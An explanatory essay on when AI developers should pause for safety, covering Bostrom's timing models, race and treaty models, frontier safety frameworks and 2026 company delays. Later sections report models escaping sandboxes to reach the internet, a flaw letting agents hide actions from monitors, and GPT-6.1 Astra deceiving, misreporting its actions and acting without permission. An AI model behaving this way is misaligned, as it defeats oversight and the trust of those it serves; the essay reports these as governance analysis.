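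Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it might be one part of a more complicated ethics and deserves separate study. He argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to caring equally about all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or climate change. He thinks concern for grandchildren favours delay but concern for parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also said that studying the consequences of different choices does not settle who should make them.

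These defences are reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but they do not make the paper a guide to policy. Bostrom says it does not by itself support any particular policy. Governments may neglect the distant future, but few politicians would treat human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Some readers doubt that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. They suggest medical research into ageing, or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them). Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify a longer wait. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause would grow from 6.3 to 18 years if background mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 a year when AGI arrived. With a lower discount rate, it would be nearly 34 years.

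Bostrom doubts that either alternative will make much difference soon. He says current methods of freezing people may already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and research into ageing has been slow. One critic fairly complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, even though he admits that a breakthrough would change his conclusions. An AI system well short of superintelligence might speed up such research, and Bostrom mentions this as another reason to pause late.

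Other critics doubt that everyone would receive the assumed 1,400 years of healthy life, because rich people or countries might keep the treatments for themselves. They also point out that Bostrom's calculations leave out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom says he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and that his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years.

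That answers the objection that the lifespan is too short, but a much smaller benefit would make the recommended wait far longer. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, his formula would give a wait of nearly 11 years, rather than the 8 months in his table, for a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

### Where the advice conflicts with foundations first

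Bostrom advises hurrying towards AGI and pausing late, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that badly run pauses can backfire.

Bostrom disagrees most clearly with a foundations-first order about the years before AGI exists. Gan's learn-then-replay schedule begins with a year without capability research, while Bostrom would continue that research and in many scenarios speed it up. He disagrees less with Brundage, whose plan postpones only the pooling of secrets and chips. But if pooling would bring AGI sooner, then in Bostrom's scenarios it is often better to pool early and do more of the safety work afterwards.

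Much of this disagreement depends on how much early safety research achieves. Even counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about one percentage point at the world's present death rate, or about two and a half at the death rate Bostrom uses. Gan estimates that a year of early safety work can lower the risk by far more than either figure. But if the starting risk is 10 percent and early research removes 5 percent of that risk a year, a year's delay lowers it by only half a percentage point and loses more lives than it saves.

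The two approaches differ less than the slogan suggests. Brundage's plan also allows for a late slowdown, and both men want to use evidence to decide when the most capable systems are ready. Neither approach justifies neglecting safety and security while capability advances, and Jones's estimates suggest that people alive today should want much more spending on safety.

Bostrom's late pause also needs foundations that his models leave out. In those models, a finished system endangers nobody until launch, so researchers can study it safely for a year or more. In practice, thieves could steal it before then, or it could attack outsiders during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A developer that wants to pause late therefore has to start building a secure site and working monitors while capability research is still under way.

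## Rivals, and how much delay a lead allows

A developer that stops for safety work, whether early or late, controls only its own schedule. If a rival is two months behind and keeps going, it will match the paused model in two months and then pass it. People will face much the same danger, possibly from a less careful company, and the pause will only have changed which company gets there first. How long a developer can usefully wait depends on how fast a rival can catch up and whether the rival would stop too.

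### Why competitors cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety work slows a team down, so its speed is its skill level minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.

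Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.7 and its rival 0.5, and each thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe. The rival will then give up all its safety if that helps it win. The leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead, so the winning AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival would get half the benefit of the leader's success, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. The rival would then have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to overtake the leader, which would leave it no better off than letting the leader win.

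More teams make the lead smaller. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If the teams are fully hostile and know each other's skill, the probability of catastrophe is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

Surprisingly, catastrophe is less likely when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that doesn't know how far behind it is has less reason to sacrifice all safety for speed. The best safety level works out at one half with two teams and one fifth with five, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 50 and 80 percent respectively.

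Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of firms and their resources affect the race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

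Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. This gives some support to pooling, although a merger may not change competitors' behaviour much if several strong ones stay outside it.

### When rivals would stop together

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he too would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two firms might not stop even when both want to.

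In their model, each firm advances at the same steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. Each firm therefore compares the percentage increase in its profits from a little more progress with the chance of disaster in the time that progress takes.

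The main example treats profits as shares of a fixed prize and assumes that each extra month of progress improves a firm's odds against its rival by about 10 percent. Two equal firms would each gain about 5 percent in profits from a month's advance if the other stood still. If the monthly hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, it reaches 5 percent at month 25, and from then on neither firm gains by continuing alone. A firm whose rival never started would stop at about month 12, because it would already have three quarters of the prize.

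Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions instantly, they always stop somewhere between these two dates. In this example, the total probability of disaster is 13 percent if they stop at month 12 and 46 percent if they stop at month 25. Competition can therefore more than triple this probability, even when both firms are rational and perfectly informed.

The two firms stop by month 25 because each knows that if it stops then, its rival will see this and want to stop too. If they detect a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. With faster detection they eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot, though by less the faster detection is.

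The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can then make matters worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that information before stopping itself.

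These results are consistent with the older finding that not knowing a rival's skill helps, because they concern a different kind of information. A team that knows a rival's skill can work out how much safety it must give up to win, whereas a team that sees a rival has stopped can stop more safely itself. Coordinated pacing therefore needs proof that training has stopped much more than a public ranking of who is ahead.

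An experiment also supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to copy their opponent's last choice, whether safe or unsafe.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model firms that pause, learn something about safety and start again. They also assume that existing systems are harmless once development stops, which the Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to doubt.

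### What the estimates of the lead measure

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and after a halt there would be no new ones to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much copying these figures imply. The follower advances through its own research at speed a, and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's know-how, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

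ln(1 + u) / δ months,

which is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the original lead. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up require a u of about 3.9, so about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. With a four-month lead the share would be 94 percent, and with an eight-month lead 58 percent. Nobody has measured it directly. If diffusion contributed nothing, a follower six months behind would catch up in about six months.

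The table compares these figures with two shorter ones from the evidence on cyberattacks. Its last column uses Gan's baseline formula for safety knowledge and assumes that a leader pauses for the stated time and moves all its capability compute to safety, so that safety gets 55 percent of the total.

| Estimate | What it measures | Time | Later danger that the pause removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic | Time to match Mythos Preview's score on one simulated network | About 5 weeks | 19 percent |
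| Open models behind the best | AISI's estimate for cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 52 to 73 percent |
| China behind the United States | Present gap | 4 to 8 months | 52 to 77 percent |
| China catching a halted United States | Time until the lead is gone | About 12 months | 89 percent |

The percentages depend on the same guess about safety research as Gan's other results, so the comparison with actual projects is probably more useful. Five weeks would be enough to extend existing monitors to all tests and check that test machines are offline. Four to eight months might be enough to build and test new filters. A year would be enough to run a trial like the biology study and publish its results. None of these periods is long enough to build SL5 data centres for training.

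The lag of open models behind the frontier differs from a national lead because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the makers of open models learn from the frontier, as China does, a halt at the frontier would slow them too.

A developer can slow down without stopping completely. Gan shows that a leader stays ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the baseline, this takes only 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, because the follower's own research moves at 13 percent of the leader's pace when starting from the same level of capability. However, a leader that does so little research has almost no time to respond if the follower speeds up. The result also depends on the share of diffusion, which has not been measured.

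### What a racing follower does to the case for slowing down

When Gan adds a follower whose safety knowledge grows half as fast, the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 80 percent. The next table shows what happens when only the leader slows down. In the middle column, the danger ends when the first country reaches the top level of capability, for example because its AI protects everyone. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

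| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| 5 percent of compute for capability, 25 percent for safety | 41 percent | 86 percent |
| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71 percent | 96 percent |
| Lag on models used for research | 87 percent | 97 percent |
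| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 percent | 99 percent |

The ceiling and the lag lower the leader's risk but raise the world's. Both slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level with less safety knowledge. A racing rival is therefore a serious problem for the late slowdown that the AI Futures Project prefers. It is also a problem for Bostrom's late pause if the rival is close behind.

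In the last column, even a year of safety research achieves little, because the follower later takes the same risks. Sharing safety results then becomes much more valuable. If the leader gives 7.7 percent of its compute to capability and 25 percent to safety, the probability of catastrophe is 90 percent, but it falls to 35 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that expects others to follow should therefore publish safety methods that do little to improve capability.

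Early security helps by slowing diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to nearly 15 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the probability in the middle column falls from 29 to 18 percent.

### How a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are. Several depend on how governments design the pause.

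A pause could move the work elsewhere, perhaps to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. This is most likely when others are close behind and have enough chips and engineers to continue. The risk is a strong objection to one American company pausing alone, because its competitors have similar resources. It is a weaker objection to a national pause if China depends heavily on American progress, but the United States would still lose its lead if the pause lasted longer than China needed to catch up.

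A pause that exempts national security could move research from civilian companies into the military. Bostrom expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. The pause could cover military projects too, but a government may refuse to include them if it cannot verify that its rival's military has also stopped. The problem is therefore especially likely under a purely domestic pause. An international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid it if inspectors can enter military sites.

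Cheating on a pause becomes attractive when a secret project can gain a useful advantage before anyone finds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers today's frontier projects fairly visible because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. If methods improve during a pause, it will become harder to police. Bostrom notes that false accusations could start a conflict even if everyone has complied.

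A pause might also come too early. If nothing bad happens and researchers have little to show for the time, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. A call for a pause can also discredit the people who made it if developers carry on and nothing bad happens. The 2023 open letter is a partial test of this, since developers did not stop and no catastrophe followed. People evidently still took the idea seriously, because employees of frontier companies signed a letter about pacing three years later.

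The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing makes later pacing easier because it sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to do it. The group also fears that a government that plans to wait until coding is fully automated may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. Whether an early pause helps or harms a later one probably depends on how burdensome it is and whether it produces something useful. That favours starting with a modest trial, such as the group's 5 percent minimum for safety research.

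Overhang is the easiest problem to quantify. If compute keeps doubling every six months, a one-year pause leaves the world with four times as much. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of compute, so research would restart twice as fast. After a five-year pause, there would be 1,024 times as much compute, and research could go 32 times as fast. Better algorithms would add to the jump. People would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, dangerous models might run on consumers' computers, where no government could control them.

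This requires that chip production continues at its old pace and that developers may use the new chips freely when the pause ends. A rule for restarting could prevent the jump. After five years of such growth, a company could progress at its original speed using about 0.05 percent of its compute. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because each company would have enormous unused capacity and strong reasons to use it. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder". To guard against the collapse of an international agreement, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could race ahead with its saved chips.

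A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom thinks the people in charge might always have reasons to wait a little longer, particularly if one body controlled development worldwide. An agreement can guard against this by stating which evidence would end the pause and requiring a new decision to extend it. Competition makes a permanent halt less likely, but also makes it harder to pause at all.

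These problems are smallest when the leading developer pauses to take extra precautions, using up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more political risk. An international ban can last longest and has the greatest risk of becoming permanent or requiring an oppressive system of control.

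### How long an agreement could last

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, but international agreements could gain years or even decades. In the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities.

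Gan finds that lengthening the pause matters more than having the second country join it. If the danger ends with the first arrival, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. A joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent, and 36 months to 2.3 percent. But if each country remains dangerous until its own arrival, the probability is 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause.

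To see whether such a pause would hold, Gan gives each country four possible payoffs on an arbitrary scale:

- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, the other country may discover the cheating and resume development, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. A joint pause gives each country 2.5, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting away with it is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent. Inspectors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret programme in time.

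"In time" means before the cheating country has caught up with the frozen leader. If the follower began cheating at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries go on acquiring chips, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspections have to become more intensive to keep the same chance of discovery, and eventually they cost more than the 1.5 points that each country gains from cooperating. In the baseline, this happens after 18.9 months.

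| Change to the baseline | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cooperation never starts |

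Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The more informative finding is that growing compute shortens the time to respond even though neither country's models have improved. A treaty that also limited new chips would slow this shortening and reduce the overhang. The result for countries with equal compute suggests that an agreement may be easier to reach while one side is clearly ahead, though the leader may then feel less need for one.

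Gan's standard for deterrence is also low, since a country that cheats at the threshold still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Governments would probably want much better odds if they thought a secret advance could threaten their survival. Each country would lose about 5.2 points on Gan's scale from the inspections needed at the start to hold a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent. That is more than three times what it gains from the agreement. This is a strong reason to start work now on less burdensome verification, which takes time to develop.

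A threat to restart must also be credible. Under the much higher risks Gan uses for AI development itself, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. A very dangerous race gives both countries more reason to agree, but it also makes the threat to punish cheating less credible.

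The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. It also examines a scenario in which countries restrain each other by threatening to sabotage projects that go too far. That arrangement needs security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work, so SL5 would tend to undermine it. If developers build SL5 sites early, governments will need agreed inspections to learn what their spies can no longer see.

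### The 2026 calls for pacing and the case against them

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but not for a pause, so people who disagree about when to slow down can sign it. The tools it describes include the cheaper verification that Gan's agreements need.

Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gan cites it and the AI Futures Project for the main political objection to such proposals, that a government restraining its own companies may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme.

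Some opponents draw a stronger conclusion from this objection. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the argument before disputing it: if one country doesn't build AGI, another will. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival was at stake. On this view, a pause that would end the United States' lead is dangerous even if it makes AI somewhat safer.

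Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much smaller risk. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. That is convincing if a race is likely to end in a loss of control, since the winner would gain nothing. It is less convincing to a government that thinks the technical risk is small and its rival untrustworthy. Verification would help to reduce that government's distrust, but changing its view of the technical risk would require better evidence.

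People who think racing is necessary still have a reason to put security first. The AI Futures Project argues that, because models are so poorly protected now, slowing down to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when a lead matters most.

In July, Axios' *First look* described the political obstacles to Plan A as a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that his group thought it right to recommend what would be good even if its audience probably wouldn't listen.

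The administration has since chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a model of competing companies to the accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors with good access could later check whether a company had slowed down. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company that wanted to wait would still have to decide how much of its lead to risk.

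## Rules at AI companies that make progress wait for safety and security

Many leading AI companies have tried to decide in advance when they will wait for safety and security. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how each company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models. The central rule is that if tests show a model has reached a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it takes the next step.

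*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing a measure of the danger with a measure of the protection. A company might decide, for instance, that once a model can help a novice through 40 percent of the steps towards making a virus, its filters must stop 999 of every 1,000 requests for that help. If the filters fall short, the company pauses development or release until they improve. The paper also calls for a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

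A rule may make further training, use inside the company or public release wait, but a rule that covered only release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

### What three companies promise

| Company | Trigger | Required safeguards | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | A model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Release |
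| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A model could open new routes to severe harm | The same standard, during development too | Development and release |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Security measures and a safety case | Release, and some large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | A model reaches a capability threshold | Safeguards that match the danger | Development, but only if Anthropic has a substantial lead |

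The two OpenAI levels come from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An internal group of advisers judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as the overall risk does not rise.

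In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases beyond public releases to cover large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Nevo found that the company's security targets were modest at the time.

OpenAI has since added a more general rule. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next, whether or not it has crossed a threshold. During research, when staff know least about how a model will behave, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, they rely more on its own training.

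### When the warning is shorter than the work

Conditional rules provide safeguards "just in time", while front-loading means starting work on them before any test shows a need. With the just-in-time order, a company does not pay for protection against abilities its models never acquire, and its engineers can design the protection for a model they know. This largely avoids the problem Ord called nearsightedness.

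The drawback is that some safeguards take longer to build than a company has before its model reaches the threshold. If a company's tests give five months' warning and it needs three months to build a filter, it doesn't have to wait. If it instead needs two years to build a secure data centre, it has to stop for 19 months, and rivals would probably overtake it long before the pause ended. It will then be under great pressure to release the model anyway or rewrite the rule.

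AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks shows how early companies would have to start work on slow safeguards. Suppose a company's threshold is a task that takes a human expert 20 hours, about as long as capturing AISI's simulated network. The company should start on a safeguard that takes three months when its models can handle tasks of about 13 hours, and on one that takes two years when they can handle tasks of 35 minutes. A test built around 20-hour attacks would show no danger at that earlier point.

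A framework could solve much of this problem by adding an earlier threshold, at which the company must start the slow work but doesn't have to stop anything else. This would be a form of front-loading, triggered by the threshold. Someone would have to estimate how long each safeguard takes and update the estimate as progress speeds up.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports the reasons given by Jared Kaplan, the co-founder in charge of the policy. He said Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or a law, but neither had followed. He also argued that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued could no longer study them and would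 have no credibility on risks.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies, wrote that the old commitments created pressure for internal risk assessments to understate what a model could do, without much benefit for safety. He also thought that staff make faster progress towards a demanding but achievable goal than towards one out of reach.

Karnofsky's first point applies to any rule under which a company runs the test that decides whether it must wait. Independent testers would reduce the pressure. Building the safeguards early would also reduce it, because a company that already has them loses little by admitting that its model is dangerous.

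Shakeel Hashim accepted in Transformer that the change makes sense on its own terms, since the world is not much safer if Anthropic withholds a model while others release equally dangerous ones. But he thought it abandoned the clear principle that a company should not build what it cannot confidently make safe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, but he thought "will not" would be more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments do not work, and hoped that admitting this would strengthen the case for measures that companies cannot discard so easily.

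Anthropic still promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. It would therefore pause when it has the least to lose by pausing, much like the leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Dario Amodei has since said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so this condition may rarely be met.

### How long companies waited in 2026

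The table lists the main occasions on which OpenAI and Anthropic held back their own work after the summer's break-ins.

| Company and time | What waited | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Not stated | Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in |
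| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, and cyber tests with outside companies | Several weeks | Safeguards after breaches in its own tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, from September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Deception, and acting without permission |
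| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Only the first of these delays clearly followed from a capability threshold. Most of the others followed an incident or a disappointing test of a model's behaviour, and Anthropic says its latest delay was voluntary. The thresholds that companies spent years defining therefore explain little of the waiting. This is partly because the frameworks focus on models' capabilities, while the summer's problems came from models acting in ways nobody had asked for.

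The delays to training were also short, from 11 days to a little over six weeks. Companies can complete only quick safeguards in that time, so they still have to start slower ones while capability research continues.

### What OpenAI did with its pauses

The main safeguard from OpenAI's August work was wider live monitoring, and the company has not published its cost. The work left at least one gap. On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models.

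OpenAI then rebuilt the environment in which its models train. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation, so that a model that gets through one layer should still face the next. Restricted software environments limit what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

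OpenAI tested these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. They escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

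One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the world's web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. The pause therefore protected outsiders as well as OpenAI, a benefit that models of delay usually leave out.

Eleven days of concentrated testing clearly produced results, but it is harder to know whether eleven days was enough, because OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

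### A model withheld for its behaviour

OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to pull the model. Jain said it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

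A framework based on capability thresholds might have allowed this release, because the problem was a decline in behaviour rather than a new dangerous ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This suggests that the decision served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a profitable model were dangerous only to people other than its users.

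OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model, which comes from the earlier and usually more expensive stage of training, and to repeat the reinforcement learning. It therefore lost a release and part of the training work, but not the whole investment. The company has not said how large the loss was.

### Anthropic's delay to its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was slowing down but not stopping. The company delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text and other data, from November to January. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe.

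Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, and improving the data and exercises that shape a model's behaviour. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

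These are mostly foundations in Brundage's sense. The staff also come largely from the teams that make models more capable, so the company is changing the order of its work as well as its speed.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and limited the internal use of one model until it has done more testing.

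A separate rule keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for the first 14 days after training. Work on safety and security is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days, while the AI Futures Project's version lasts nine months. Fourteen days is long enough for a round of tests but too short to reveal problems that appear only after weeks of use.

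Amodei calls the delays costly, and compares six weeks with the few months that separate American companies and the six to 12 months that separate American and Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic gave up an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China, if Chinese developers kept their old pace and other American companies also waited. Not all of them did, so Anthropic mainly lost ground to its American rivals.

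Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will be able to check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, which also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The critic accepts that a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, and so believes that the schedule did change. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

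An earlier wait may have involved a larger sacrifice. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Because the delay applied to release, the company could keep using the model and learning from it.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Companies' spending also indicates how seriously they take the foundations. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

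OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount, used continuously for four years, would be less than 4 percent of the compute available in that time. If the total doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would be less than half a percent. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team the compute was meant for never received the promised amount, and OpenAI dissolved that team less than a year after announcing it.

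The figures for 2026 are well below Bengio's figure of one third. Gan cites Anthropic's account that it used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of the year. If research used all the compute that does not serve paying customers, about 73 percent, safety's share of total compute would be about 4 percent. That is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes for a company at full speed, and slightly below the lowest minimum that the AI Futures Project wants to test.

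Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. This is higher than the figure for safety research, but the two measure different things. Monitoring catches misbehaviour by models already in use, whereas safety research should make later models less dangerous. The figures therefore cannot be added together, and neither is an update of the other.

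Compute is also a poor measure of security work, so these percentages may all understate the change made by transferring more than 100 technical employees. Anthropic has not said what share of its technical staff they represent, or how long the latest group will stay.

### Safety cases before training continues

Thresholds do not specify what counts as adequate protection. OpenAI partly addressed this on 29 September by proposing that developers work towards a safety case for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts.

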